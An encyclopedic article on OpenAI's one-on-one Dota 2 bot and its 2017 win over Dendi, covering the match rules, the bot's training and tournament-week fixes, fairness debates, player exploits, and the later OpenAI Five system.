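# OpenAI's Dota 2 bot and its win over Dendi at The International 2017

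## The match, its rules and what they left out

On 11 August 2017 a computer program beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a Ukrainian professional player, at a one-against-one form of the video game Dota 2. The match took place at the KeyArena in Seattle, on the main stage of The International, the yearly world championship run by the game's publisher, Valve. OpenAI, then a non-profit research company in San Francisco, had built the program and trained it mostly by having it play against copies of itself. Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI in 2015, announced the result that night as a feat beyond chess and Go. Several people who knew the game answered that the program had played only a small part of it.

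### The full game

Two teams of five players fight on a square map with bases in opposite corners. The first team to destroy the Ancient, the main building in the enemy's base, wins. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. The teams pick their heroes before play starts, in a stage called the draft. Sottek, in *The world's best Dota 2 players just got destroyed*, counted 113 heroes at the time of the match.

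Three lanes join the two bases. Every 30 seconds, a new group of creeps, which are weak computer-controlled soldiers, sets off down each lane (Smerity, *What to pay attention to in the OpenAI Five Benchmark*). They march until they meet the other side's creeps and fight them. Towers guard the lanes and shoot nearby enemies. The whole map has 22 towers (Peng, 2018, *OpenAI’s Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery*).

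A player earns gold for an enemy creep by landing the killing blow, called the last hit. A player can also "deny" a creep by killing one of their own when it is close to death, so that the opponent gets no gold for it. For much of the early game, two opponents stand a few steps apart, each waiting for the right moment to strike a creep and trying to spoil the other's timing. A hero also gains experience when enemy creeps die nearby. Experience raises the hero's level and makes its abilities stronger, and gold buys items, so small early leads tend to grow.

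Each team sees only the ground near its own heroes, creeps and buildings. An opponent who walks out of view may have gone home to heal or may be on the way to help kill somebody in another lane, and the five players on the other team have to guess which and respond together. A game lasts about 45 minutes, according to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017).

### One against one

In a one-against-one (1v1) match, two players use the same hero in the middle lane. A dead hero comes back after a wait, and a player wins by killing the other's hero twice or by destroying a tower. Guinness World Records' *First computer to beat a Dota 2 world champion*, an entry for one of the bot's private wins that week, also lists a time limit. After ten minutes, the player with more kills wins, or, if kills are tied, the player with more last hits and denies.

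The hero in OpenAI's games was Shadow Fiend. PCGamesN (2013), reporting on an earlier 1v1 tournament, explained that each last hit raises Shadow Fiend's damage by two. A player who falls behind on last hits therefore does less damage, which makes the next ones harder to get. Shadow Fiend's main spell, Raze, hits only opponents standing in a spot a fixed distance in front of the hero. MCV, a games trade magazine, called it relatively tricky to land.

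Before the two heroes meet, each player walks in front of their own creeps to slow them down, a trick known as the creep block. The player who does it better gets the fight closer to their own tower, and their opponent has to attack uphill.

### Dendi against the bot

Dendi had won the first International, in 2011, and OpenAI described him as an "old-school crowd favorite". He had competed 1v1 before, in a championship that Valve ran beside the 2013 International, where he won his first-round match in a deciding game of Shadow Fiend and lost in the next round. In 2017, as MCV noted, he had failed to qualify for the main tournament for the first time. He was there for a show match, and he came down to the stage to thumping bass, like a boxer before a title fight.

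The bot started with a creep block that Mineski's *TI7* (2017) rated as perfect almost to the river in the middle of the map. It then took nearly every available last hit and deny while trading blows with Dendi, and pulled a full level ahead. Crosbie, in *What OpenAI Victory in Dota 2 Means for the Future of eSports*, gives the score of the first game as two kills to one. Dendi got his one kill at the same moment he died for the second time, so it did not affect the result. Digital Trends' *OpenAI bot crushes top players at Dota 2 tournament* (2017) timed the game at ten minutes, and Peng timed it at slightly less.

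The second game was much shorter. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI's Dota 2 Bot Defeats World's Best Pro Player* (2017), the bot got the first kill quickly and Dendi conceded. He then declined a third game, which GeekWire (2017) reported as a refusal. OpenAI had billed the match as a best of three, so at 2–0 a third game could not have changed the result.

Dendi talked throughout. He kept saying "This guy is scary," and at one point, when the bot rushed at him, he said "Please stop bullying me!" Early in the first game the host asked him whether it felt like playing a person, and according to Crosbie he answered "Uhhhh… nope". Afterwards Dendi was less sure, saying the bot felt "a little bit like human" but also like something else. Crosbie, who had played and watched the game for over a decade, wrote that he had never seen such dominance over a professional.

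### The week's private games

In the days before the stage match, Valve brought professionals to a room under the arena to play the bot in private. OpenAI published the results on 16 August, along with each player's MMR, Dota 2's public skill rating. For scale, OpenAI added that 58% of players are rated below 3,000 and 99.99% below 7,500.

| Date | Player | OpenAI's description | MMR | Result (bot's wins first) |
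|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Blitz | former professional | 6,200 | 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt | professional | 8,500 | 2–1 |
| 7 August | CC&C | professional | 8,900 | 3–0 |
| 9 August | Arteezy | professional, top player | 10,000 | 10–0 |
| 10 August | SumaiL | professional, top 1v1 player | 8,300 | 6–0 |
| 10 August | SumaiL, against the 9 August bot | as above | 8,300 | 1–2 |
| 11 August | Dendi | professional, former world champion | 7,300 | 2–0 |

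Dendi had the lowest rating (MMR) of the bot's opponents that week except for Blitz, and was rated slightly below the 7,500-rated semi-professional whom OpenAI used as a tester. MMR is only a rough guide to 1v1 skill because it comes from the team game. Still, the games against Arteezy and SumaiL are better evidence of the bot's strength than the games against Dendi that the crowd saw.

OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the announcement published on the day of the match, called the bot "undefeated against many top professionals" and gave SumaiL and Arteezy as examples. The table of results OpenAI published five days later does not quite support this. Pajkatt won a game using an item the bot had not encountered in training, though he lost the series 2–1, so the bot was still undefeated against him if series are counted instead of games. SumaiL lost six games to the newest version, then played the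 previous day's version. OpenAI wrote that "he goes 2–1", which most naturally means that he won two games out of three. OpenAI credits that same version with beating Arteezy ten times in a row. Monday's three opponents had all said that SumaiL would work out how to beat the bot, and Arteezy had said that SumaiL could.

Without using the word "undefeated", OpenAI could fairly have claimed a remarkable record: the bot it fielded each day never lost a series and won 26 of the 27 games in its list.

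The other discrepancies are small. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (November 2017), OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said he thought the main SumaiL score was 5–0, and he recalled eleven or maybe ten games against Arteezy. He also mentioned games on the Tuesday against popular commentators, which the published list leaves out. The list is probably more reliable because it was written within a week of the games. Guinness World Records says the same version of the bot beat SumaiL and Dendi. According to OpenAI, Dendi faced a newer version that won 60% of its games against its predecessor.

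OpenAI's labels for its opponents also need some care. SumaiL was not the 1v1 champion that Crosbie called him, though he may have been the best 1v1 player in the world. GosuGamers (2017) reported that SumaiL and Arteezy both lost in the first round of the 1v1 event at the Dota 2 Asia Championships in March 2017. Each lost only one game, which is weak evidence of their skill. According to GosuGamers' *iG Vitality* (2017), Zhang "Paparazi" Chengjun won the event by beating Amer "Miracle-" Al-Barkawi in the final, and neither of them is on OpenAI's list.

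### How standard the rules were

OpenAI wrote that the bot had played "under standard tournament rules" and that it had added no simplifications for the AI's benefit. The Guinness entry lists what those rules excluded, and the exclusions were considerable:

- the Bottle, a refillable flask that restores health and mana (the energy that spells use up)
- runes, temporary power-ups that appear in the river
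- shrines, buildings that heal nearby heroes
- jungling, which means leaving the lane to kill neutral monsters for gold
- Soul Ring, an item that trades health for mana
- Infused Raindrop, an item that absorbs part of the damage from spells such as Raze

Together, the bans keep both players in the lane and make it harder to recover from a bad exchange, so the match depends mostly on last-hitting, positioning and aim.

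OpenAI did not draw up this list to suit its bot. The rules of the March tournament, as GosuGamers printed them, ban the same six things, require Shadow Fiend, and set the same winning conditions of two kills or one tower. The only visible difference is the ten-minute limit, which is not in the tournament's published rules. Arteezy's game there ran to the twentieth minute. No report suggests that the limit decided either of Dendi's games.

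These rules were only loosely "standard", because 1v1 tournaments were rare and their rules varied. The March 2017 tournament was the first in three years. In Valve's 2013 championship, players could use runes and the Bottle, and a tower win took two towers. GosuGamers' *TI3 1v1 tournament commences* called that championship a side event. Its players named their own favourite heroes for the first two games and used Shadow Fiend only in a decider. Even the March 2017 tournament dropped its Shadow Fiend rule during the final, when the loser of the first game chose the next hero and Miracle- chose Puck. A bot that could play only Shadow Fiend might have reached that final, but a human who lost the first game could have beaten it by naming any other hero.

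Dota players still used the 1v1 format years after the match. ONE Esports (2022) described a 1v1 with Shadow Fiend as the classic way to settle any dispute in Dota, and reported that a professional tournament that year had used one, with SumaiL as one of the two players, to break a tie between two teams.

OpenAI was right that people had written these rules for human players. But it had also chosen one of the narrowest forms of Dota 2 that professionals play.

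### What one hero and one lane leave out

The day after the match, Alex Irpan explained in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* why the restrictions matter to a machine-learning researcher. OpenAI had released few details, so he assumed, as a rule of thumb, that anything not shown in a demonstration did not work yet. He inferred that the bot could probably play only Shadow Fiend against Shadow Fiend. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* soon stated this as fact.

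Irpan saw two advantages in the restriction. The bot has to learn only one character, and one set of learned behaviour can serve for both players, which makes it simple to train the bot against itself. Neither advantage holds in the full game. With all 113 heroes available, there are about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> ways to fill two teams of five, and a good player adjusts to the line-up on both sides. The Dendi match used a single line-up, which the bot had trained on from the start.

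He compared the bot to an earlier one for the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*. That bot could also beat professionals, but only if both players used the character Captain Falcon, on one particular stage, with the players in fixed slots. He called this cool but limited. The similarity made him suspect that OpenAI had used an existing algorithm and a good deal of engineering, without needing many new ideas.

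The lack of teammates changes which skills the game tests. Players distinguish "micro", the precise second-to-second control of a hero, from "macro", the larger decisions about where to be on the map and what to go after. Irpan, who played a rival game, *League of Legends*, had heard that 1v1 is mostly micro. He expected that a program could learn micro by trial and error, but thought macro would be hard. Crosbie, who did play Dota, thought much the same and compared 1v1 to a home-run derby in baseball. One could build a machine that hits every pitch out of the park without getting any closer to a team of robots that can play an inning.

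Peng wrote that the win proved reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a numerical reward, could work in a game that calls for long-range strategy. A ten-minute game in one lane is weak evidence for that. It requires some planning, since a last hit in the first minute still helps in the fifth, but far less than a full team game, where players have to choose their fights over 45 minutes.

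### Musk's comparison with chess and Go

Musk wrote on Twitter that night that OpenAI was the first to beat the world's best players in competitive esports, and that the game was "Vastly more complex than traditional board games like chess & Go." The reference to Go was aimed at Google DeepMind, a rival laboratory whose program AlphaGo had beaten the leading Go player Lee Sedol in March 2016.

The claim to be first is doubtful, because the *Melee* bot had already beaten several professionals, though Irpan doesn't say how good they were. When OpenAI's five-player system beat the world champions in April 2019, OpenAI (2019) called this the first time an AI had beaten esports professionals on a livestream. But Dendi had lost to OpenAI's bot on a livestream twenty months earlier, so the later claim is true only if a 1v1 game doesn't count as the esport.

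There are good reasons to rank the full game above chess and Go in complexity. The Verge's *Did Elon Musk’s AI champ destroy humans at video games?* called the claim "completely true" of Dota 2 in general. The game runs in real time, hides information that a chess player would see on the board, and adds teamwork, more than a hundred heroes and a large stock of items. Fortune (2017) likewise wrote that Dota 2 has far more possible states than Go. Peng writes that OpenAI eventually divided a hero's options into 170,000 possible actions, against an average of 35 in chess and 250 in Go. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts everything a hero might do, and can count aiming at two neighbouring spots as two actions, while the others are averages of the moves open to a player in a given position. The 170,000 figure also comes from OpenAI's later five-player system.

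All of this describes the full game, but the bot played the 1v1 version. The Verge pointed this out and concluded that 1v1 was "probably not as complex as Go". It relied on the judgement of Vlad Savov, a colleague and keen Dota player, that 1v1 has only a fraction of the full game's complexity. That doesn't prove the point, because a fraction of something vastly more complex than Go could still be more complex than Go, and 1v1 keeps the real-time play and some of the hidden information. Nobody in the argument gave a figure for the complexity of the 1v1 game. But Musk made the comparison, and he gave no grounds for it that apply to a match between two Shadow Fiends in one lane.

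OpenAI described the match more carefully than its backer Elon Musk did. Its announcement specified 1v1 in the first sentence, and in the last paragraph described the full game and named a team of five bots as the next step. In a follow-up post, OpenAI answered the complaint about the format by noting that some tournaments include 1v1, but conceded that "1v1 is complicated, but 5v5 is an ocean of complexity."

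Brockman told The Verge that how the bot had learned mattered more than the win. He did not think people should take for granted that a system that had only played against itself had found strategies good enough for top professionals. Denny Britz, an AI researcher whose blog post on the match had circulated widely, replied in the same article that nobody could tell what the technical contribution was until OpenAI published a paper. Brockman had already set a date for the full game, saying "Just wait for next year's International."

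## How the bot was trained and changed during the tournament

Britz had a point, because on the day of the match OpenAI had published almost nothing about how the bot worked. Five days later OpenAI outlined the bot's inputs, actions and rewards, but added, "We're not ready to talk about agent internals". It disclosed the learning algorithm, the computing power and the bot's reaction time in June 2018, when it introduced its five-player system, OpenAI Five. The most detailed account is *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), which OpenAI first released in 2019. The paper covers OpenAI Five, so its details may not all hold for the 1v1 bot.

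### The first bots

OpenAI chose Dota 2 partly for convenience. Brockman told Y Combinator that he went down the list of the most popular games on the streaming site Twitch. *League of Legends* came first, but it did not run on Linux and outside programs had no way to control it. Dota 2 had neither problem. Valve happened to release its bot API in December 2016, an interface that gives a program the state of the game as numbers and accepts the program's commands.

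Rafal Jozefowicz, who had played three or four games of Dota but watched more than a thousand hours of it, first spent about three months writing a bot by hand, rule by rule. The scripted bot could get 70 last hits in ten minutes unopposed, but it still lost to reasonable human players. His colleague Jakub Pachocki then tried reinforcement learning while Szymon Sidor, another researcher on the project, was on holiday. When Sidor came back, the learned bot, which had taken a week or two to build, was beating the scripted one. By August, OpenAI put the learned bot's pace at about 97 last hits in ten minutes, out of a possible 101.

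### The training loop

The bot is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. The adjustable numbers start out random, and training changes them a little at a time.

The network receives a description of the game from the bot API ten times per second of play, and never receives images of the screen. The description covers the heroes, the creeps, the courier (a unit that carries items from the shop) and the terrain near the bot's own hero. OpenAI listed these kinds of information in 2017 and gave the rate and the size of each description, about 3.3 kilobytes, in 2018.

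The bot assigns a probability to each action open to it, such as moving to a spot, attacking a unit or using an item. It then picks one at random according to those probabilities and sends it to the game. Early in training, the bot just wanders about.

Training used a shaped reward, meaning that the bot earned rewards for intermediate gains during the game as well as for winning. In 2017 OpenAI listed rewards for winning, health and last hits, and in 2018 it added kills to the list. The exact amounts that Berner and colleagues list are for OpenAI Five: 5 points for a win, −1 for dying, 0.15 for a deny and about 0.4 for a last hit, including the gold and experience it brings. A dozen or so last hits therefore earned OpenAI Five about as many points as a win.

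An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) then adjusts the network. Irpan had guessed this the day after the match, and OpenAI confirmed it in 2018. PPO tries to increase the total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

r<sub>0</sub> + γr<sub>1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>r<sub>2</sub> + γ<sup>3</sup>r<sub>3</sub> + …

Here r<sub>0</sub> is the reward at the present step, r<sub>1</sub> is the reward at the next, and γ is a number just below 1. For OpenAI Five, γ began at 0.998, which makes a reward 46 seconds away count half as much as one now. The network also learns to predict this total. PPO makes the bot's actions more likely if they lead to a better result than predicted, and less likely if they lead to a worse one. It limits how much one update can change the probabilities, so that a few lucky games do not undo what the bot has learned.

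The updated network then plays the next games, controlling both Shadow Fiends. Because the opponent improves whenever the bot does, the bot always faces an opponent of about its own strength. A bot trained this way can forget how to beat older styles of play, so OpenAI Five played a fifth of its games against its own earlier versions. Brockman's mention of a "whole population of bots" suggests that the 1v1 bot did something similar.

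OpenAI ran the loop on 60,000 processor cores and 256 graphics chips (GPUs) in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The bot gathered about 300 years of play a day. PPO made about 20 updates a minute, each on about 8.4 million observations. On these rounded figures, the bot collected roughly 95 billion observations a day and PPO processed about 240 billion, so it used each observation about two and a half times. Berner and colleagues later found that in the five-player game, using data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. If the same was true in 1v1, the bot could have learned faster than it did.

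### From March to August

On 1 March 2017, OpenAI had its first result with reinforcement learning. Drow Ranger, a hero who shoots from a distance, learned to keep hitting a scripted opponent while staying out of its reach. On 8 May, a tester rated 1,500, higher than only 15% of players, said he was improving faster than the bot. The bot beat him in early June, and by 30 June it was winning most games against a tester rated 3,000. On 8 July, it narrowly beat a semi-professional rated 7,500 for the first time.

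Sidor remembered a string of losses after that. By the week before the tournament, the bot was consistently beating the semi-professional, but he was on holiday and using a poor laptop, so the team did not treat those wins as strong evidence. Brockman thought they had about an even chance in Seattle.

In his essay *How I became a machine learning practitioner*, as copied on Readwise, Brockman credited the "core breakthrough" to Pachocki and Sidor. They had questioned the common view inside OpenAI that reinforcement learning did not scale, written a system called Rapid to spread the training over many machines, and enlarged it about every two weeks without hitting a limit. Sidor told Y Combinator that what people would consider machine-learning science took perhaps a few person-weeks, and that engineering took nearly all the rest of the time. This supports Irpan's suspicion that OpenAI had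 needed few new ideas.

OpenAI also credited randomisation with improving the bot. The March version could beat other bots but "got confused against humans". The team began to vary the units' health, speed and starting level during training, and the bot started beating people. Later, when a test player was beating it consistently, they increased the variation and the player started to lose. A bot that only plays itself tends to meet the same situations repeatedly, and varying the units exposes it to others.

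This is a before-and-after comparison, though, and the bot was also getting more training in the meantime. According to OpenAI's timeline, it did not beat even its weakest tester until June. OpenAI's post doesn't compare the bot with an otherwise identical one trained without the variation. Berner and colleagues ran such a comparison for one kind of randomisation in OpenAI Five, the random assignment of heroes to lanes, and found that it had helped little.

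There is better evidence on the effect of the shaped reward. OpenAI trained another 1v1 bot with a reward only for winning or losing. It learned about ten times more slowly, levelled off somewhat midway, and reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, which OpenAI equated with semi-professional play. The best 1v1 bot reached 90. OpenAI computed these ratings from games between bots. The 70 is impressive, because Irpan had thought it barely possible for a bot to learn such complex play from wins and losses alone. But the win-or-lose bot had only 4,500 cores and 16 GPUs, so some of the 20-point gap may come from having less computing power. Berner and colleagues ran a fairer comparison in the five-player game, with nearly identical settings. A system that learned only from wins and losses again came to beat a scripted bot consistently, but it needed far more play than the one with the shaped reward.

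### What a 60% win rate means in TrueSkill points

The bot that played Dendi won 60% of its games against the previous day's version. On the scale that Berner and colleagues use, a gap of about 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins 80% of the time. TrueSkill assumes that a player's performance varies from game to game along a bell curve, which gives

P(win) = Φ(d / s)

where d is the gap in points, s is a constant that sets the scale, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Since Φ(0.84) is 0.80, s is about 8.3 / 0.84, or 9.9. Φ(0.25) is 0.60, so a 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.25 × 9.9, or 2.5 points.

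This is consistent with OpenAI's other figures for that week, a gain of one point from a better creep block after the games with Arteezy and two points from further training before the games with SumaiL. By the same formula, the best 1v1 bot would win about 98% of its games against the win-or-lose bot.

The 2017 ratings are clearly not comparable with those on the later scale. A scripted bot that can beat only beginners rates about 105 on the later scale, while the 1v1 bot that beat professionals was rated 90 in 2017. A one-point gap may also not have represented the same difference in skill on both scales.

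### Repairs during the tournament

Two weeks before The International, the team put all its computing power into one large training run. They expected to make few changes after that, but in Seattle they ended up rebuilding the bot while it trained, working from a locker room in the arena's basement.

On Monday 7 August, Pajkatt lost to the bot twice and then bought an early Magic Wand. The wand gains a charge when a nearby enemy casts a spell, and its owner can use the charges to recover health and mana. Pajkatt tempted the bot into a fight, healed himself with the wand and other items, and won. The bot was usually very good at judging who would win a fight, but in training both sides had used a few dozen item builds that OpenAI's staff had approved, and none included an early wand.

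The team added the build to the list so that it would come up in some training games and the bot could learn its effects by playing. They had also noticed that the bot received no signal when an opponent was teleporting away, which a human player can see. Adding that signal meant giving the network more inputs, which changed the network itself. Normally they would have restarted training from random numbers and waited two weeks. This time they had to change a trained network without damaging it, a process they called surgery. Berner and colleagues describe how OpenAI later did this for OpenAI Five. The connections from a new input started at zero, so the network initially behaved exactly as before, and training strengthened them if the input was useful.

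Four people started the changes around midnight. Two of them read all the new code until six in the morning because nobody trusted one tired person to do it. At about three they were on the phone to Azure because they were exceeding a limit on the number of machines. Training resumed at eleven on Tuesday morning.

At one o'clock on Wednesday, the semi-professional tester tried the latest version and called it "completely broken". It was losing a lot of health in the first wave of creeps for no visible benefit. He tried to kill it to show how easy it was to punish, but he died instead, and he lost five games before he figured out what was happening. The bot had learned to bait its opponent by taking damage, waiting for an attack, and then turning to win the fight. The team had not directly rewarded this behavior or expected it. Sidor said that the bot seemed to be playing with people's emotions,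 though he added that it wasn't actually doing so. Brockman considered baiting a bad strategy against a really good player, but it had evidently worked against the other bots in training.

Arteezy was due at four. Monday's bot played the first wave well but was not strong enough to beat him, and the new one was excellent after the first wave. So the team wrote code to run Monday's bot for the first wave and then switch to the new one, finishing twenty minutes before Arteezy arrived. Nobody knew what would happen when the bots switched. Sidor stood next to Arteezy and watched the timer, ready to distract him if the bot did something silly.

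Meanwhile the new bot kept training. The team reasoned that if baiting was a mistake, the copies the bot played against would learn to punish it, and they did so within three hours. By Brockman's account, Arteezy's 0–10 record consisted of three losses to the stitched bot and seven to the retrained one.

On Thursday, SumaiL pointed out that the bot had learned to cast Raze from outside its opponent's view. OpenAI's staff had not known that a spell cast from out of sight adds no charge to the enemy's wand. The trick helps only against an opponent who carries such an item, so Monday night's fix may have led the bot to learn it, though OpenAI does not make that connection.

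Brockman concluded that machine learning lets a programmer get much more out of a small change. Adding one build to a list had taught the bot to handle a whole set of new situations, though it took a professional to find out which build was missing.

### "From scratch"

On the day of the match, OpenAI wrote that the bot had "learned the game from scratch by self-play" and did not use imitation learning, which trains a program to copy recorded human play. Five days later it described the method as self-play with small amounts of "coaching". The first description was too strong, because people had chosen the item builds and OpenAI picked the one the bot used in its matches. OpenAI had also trained the creep block separately, with a special reward, since it takes place before the opponent appears.

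Accounts differ on whether the bot learned creep blocking by copying humans. OpenAI's posts mention only reinforcement learning, and the one from June 2018 says the 1v1 bot did not start from human replays. But in November 2017 Brockman told Y Combinator that he had spent about a month training a network to predict what expert players did in recorded games. At first the network would zigzag as if blocking creeps even when there were none nearby. Once it blocked reliably, he handed it to a colleague, who refined it with reinforcement learning.

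In *How I became a machine learning practitioner*, Brockman identifies the colleague as Jie Tang, who used the imitation code as a starting point but soon got better results without it. Brockman does not date that change, but he says he began the imitation work in July 2017, which puts the handover close to the tournament. These accounts do not establish whether the bot that beat Dendi had a creep block that began with human play. They agree that the bot learned to fight its opponent through self-play, under a reward that people had designed.

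The separate training may not have been necessary. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reported that OpenAI's newer bots had learned the creep block by themselves. OpenAI discovered this by accident when an employee left a two-against-two bot training while he was on holiday.

### Was it a fair contest?

The day after the match, an engineer who writes as Fuzyll (2017) argued in *Fairness in Man vs. Machine Competitions* that Dendi and the bot had not been playing the same game. Dendi had to look at the screen, interpret it, estimate distances and health, decide what to do and move his hand. The bot received exact values, and its commands took effect at once. This matters a great deal in a Dota lane, where last hits depend on exact timing, but would hardly matter in chess or Go, where both players know the exact position and fast reactions bring no great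 advantage. Irpan also thought the bot's advantage lay in moving precisely and knowing the exact value of every health bar.

The bot probably could not see the whole map, though Fuzyll also suspected that it could. OpenAI wrote that it gave the bot only the kinds of information a human can see, and Berner and colleagues explain that the API does not reveal areas hidden from the player.

His claim about speed was better supported. In 2018 OpenAI said the 1v1 bot's reaction time was 67 milliseconds, or two frames of the game. According to Berner and colleagues, people typically take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see.

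OpenAI first defended the bot in its announcement, saying that it performed about as many actions per minute as an average human player and that this number has little to do with skill in Dota. That may be true, but it does not answer the objection, because a bot that acts no more often than a person can still attack first every time.

In 2018 OpenAI conceded that the differences mattered most in 1v1, but called the playing field "relatively equitable" because people had learned from the bot and adapted to it. This claim has some support. Dozens of professionals had practised against the bot, and according to Brockman and Sidor, one who played hundreds of games raised his win rate to 20 or 30% by becoming about as good as the bot at its own style of play. But he still lost at least 70% of his games after that much practice, so his results are weak evidence that the contest was even.

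Fuzyll had suggested simply delaying the bot's information by about a human reaction time. OpenAI later moved in that direction with OpenAI Five, raising its average reaction time from 80 milliseconds in June 2018 to 217 in the final version. OpenAI kept the direct data feed because rendering screen images for every training game would have taken thousands of GPUs.

In November 2025, Musk proposed a contest that would meet both objections, in which Grok 5, a planned model from his company xAI, would play the best human team at *League of Legends* in 2026. Grok 5 would have to watch the monitor through a camera, with no better than normal human eyesight, and could not react or click faster than a person. There is no sign that the match has taken place, and the new xAI model that *Forget GTA 6 (ahem)* (Allan, 2026) covered in September 2026 was Grok 4.7.

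## How players beat the bot, and how OpenAI Five followed

The bot's speed and precision mattered much less against players who did not try to outduel it. Sidor recalled on Y Combinator's podcast that OpenAI set up about 50 computers running the bot at The International and let people try to beat it any way they could. They played more than 1,000 games. OpenAI did not say how many they won, but it sorted the tricks that worked into three types.

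### Three exploits

One trick was to lead the bot's creeps away. A player walked past the fighting to the stretch between the bot's second and third towers, waited for a new group of creeps to set off, and got them to give chase. The player repeated this with each new group until dozens of creeps were following the player around the map. This left no creeps on the bot's side of the lane, so the player's own creeps could walk up to the bot's tower and wear it down. Destroying a tower wins a 1v1 match, so the player could win without beating the bot in a fight.

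Other players bought two cheap items at the start: Orb of Venom, which poisons and slows enemies the player hits, and Wind Lace, which makes the player's hero move faster. Heroes have little health at level 1, so a player who could outrun the bot could keep hitting it as it retreated, and often got a quick kill. The player then had to use the lead in gold and experience to kill the bot once more and win.

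The last trick was to kill the bot at level 1 by landing three to five Razes in a short time. OpenAI wrote that this took a lot of skill, but several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it, and they were far below Arteezy, who had lost to the bot ten times. OpenAI did not explain why the bot was vulnerable. The copies it trained against may seldom have landed so many Razes that early, in which case it would have had little reason to learn to keep its distance.

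Some tricks failed. SirActionSlacks, a popular Dota commentator, tried to distract the bot by rushing it with a courier, and it ignored him.

### Why self-play left these gaps

Sidor said the team had expected exploits, because a bot can learn only from what happens in its training games. If neither copy of the network ever walks behind the other's towers to collect creeps, the network never gets a reward or penalty for how it responds to that tactic.

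The copies could not have discovered an item trick, such as Pajkatt's early wand, that was missing from their approved list of builds. They could have discovered creep pulling, but were unlikely to. Berner and colleagues explain that trial and error rarely finds a reward that depends on a long, specific series of actions if any departure from that series leaves the agent worse off. A copy that left the lane to drag creeps would lose the shaped reward for last hits long before any tower fell. Randomising the units' health and speed does not solve this, because it doesn't change the opponent's objective.

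OpenAI thought it could fix each of the three exploits much as it had fixed the wand problem. But somebody has to find an exploit before it can be fixed, and the team game would have far too many. Sidor called five-against-five "one giant exploit", because so much of it is about turning up where the other team does not expect you.

### Beating the bot at its own game

According to *Open AI Five*, a set of seminar slides by Kollortz (2019), the first professional to beat the bot with normal play rather than an exploit did so on 7 September, evidently in 2017. SumaiL may have done so earlier, against the 9 August version, since OpenAI does not mention any trick.

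The professional who worked his way up to winning 20 to 30% of his games did so by matching the bot's own play, without relying on exploits. Sidor explained this in November when Sam Altman, then OpenAI's co-chairman, asked about it. The win rate is approximate, since Brockman remembered 20% and Sidor thought it might be 30%.

Other players used the bot for practice. One professional who had beaten it called it useless at first, then calmed down and said it would improve his training a lot. Arteezy told Brockman that last-hitting had become so routine that he could focus better. Blitz, the former professional who had lost to the bot on the Monday, told OpenAI that the bot's fast style had changed how people approached 1v1 and that everyone had adapted to keep up.

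OpenAI's semi-professional tester also used a strategy the bot had often played against him to beat a better player, Arteezy. Arteezy was ahead all game and, according to Brockman, was beating him to last hits by about half a second. As a last resort, the tester drew Arteezy away from his tower, healed through the exchange and killed him. Arteezy said that Paparazi, the winner of the March 1v1 tournament, had once used the same strategy on him, but that it was uncommon. This is only one game, but it shows that the bot had found a strategy strong players rarely used.

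### The road to five against five

OpenAI Five controlled each of its five heroes with a separate copy of one network. In May 2018, it won one game and lost one against the best team of OpenAI employees, whose skill was slightly below average. The 6 June version beat that team, a team of audience members and a team from Valve. It then won two of its first three games against both an amateur team in the 93rd percentile and a semi-professional team in the 99th.

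These games left out much of normal Dota 2. Both sides had to play the same five heroes. They could not use wards, which let a team watch distant ground, or fight Roshan, a powerful monster that drops an item that revives a hero. Each hero also had its own invulnerable courier, while in the normal game each team shared one courier that opponents could kill.

Blitz judged that OpenAI Five was only about average at last-hitting, the skill in which the 1v1 bot had been almost perfect. It was winning through teamwork and its choice of objectives. Irpan had expected these larger decisions to be the hard part for a program, so this result was more surprising than Dendi's defeat. In July, OpenAI lifted the limits on wards, Roshan and matching heroes, and slowed the system's reactions to 200 milliseconds. OpenAI saw no change in how the system played.

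Berner and colleagues list the main matches:

| Date | Opponent | Conditions | Result (bots' wins first) | Minutes per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI and audience teams | same five heroes on both sides | 4–0 | 15 to 32 |
| 5 August 2018 | Blitz and four others | 18 heroes, several couriers | 2–1 | wins 22, 25; loss 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret (private) | several couriers | 1–2 | win 17; losses 49, 39 |
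| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | preset heroes, one courier | 0–1 | 52 |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players | preset heroes, one courier | 0–1 | 46 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium (private) | preset heroes, then a draft | 3–0 | 32 to 49 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports (private) | preset, drafted and matching heroes | 4–0 | 24 to 28 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance (private) | draft | 3–0 | 17 to 32 |
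| 13 April 2019 | OG | draft from 17 heroes | 2–0 | 38, 21 |

The match on 5 August was a public exhibition in San Francisco against five human players, four of whom had been professionals. OpenAI Five drafted its own heroes for the first two games. The network could estimate its chance of winning, so OpenAI (2018) computed that estimate for 11 million possible match-ups and searched for the best picks. For the third game, the audience chose a deliberately bad line-up for the bots. OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began, and it lost. This weakness differed from the 2017 exploits because the system's own estimate reflected it.

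In the August games, all three of OpenAI Five's wins took 25 minutes or less, and every loss took more than 35. Berner and colleagues say that the early system tended to take big group fights rather than build up resources. If it got ahead, it won quickly, but it had no way to recover once it fell behind. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) said that OpenAI Five kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games at the tournament in Vancouver. The Register's *Game over, machines* blamed the second loss on weak strategic planning.

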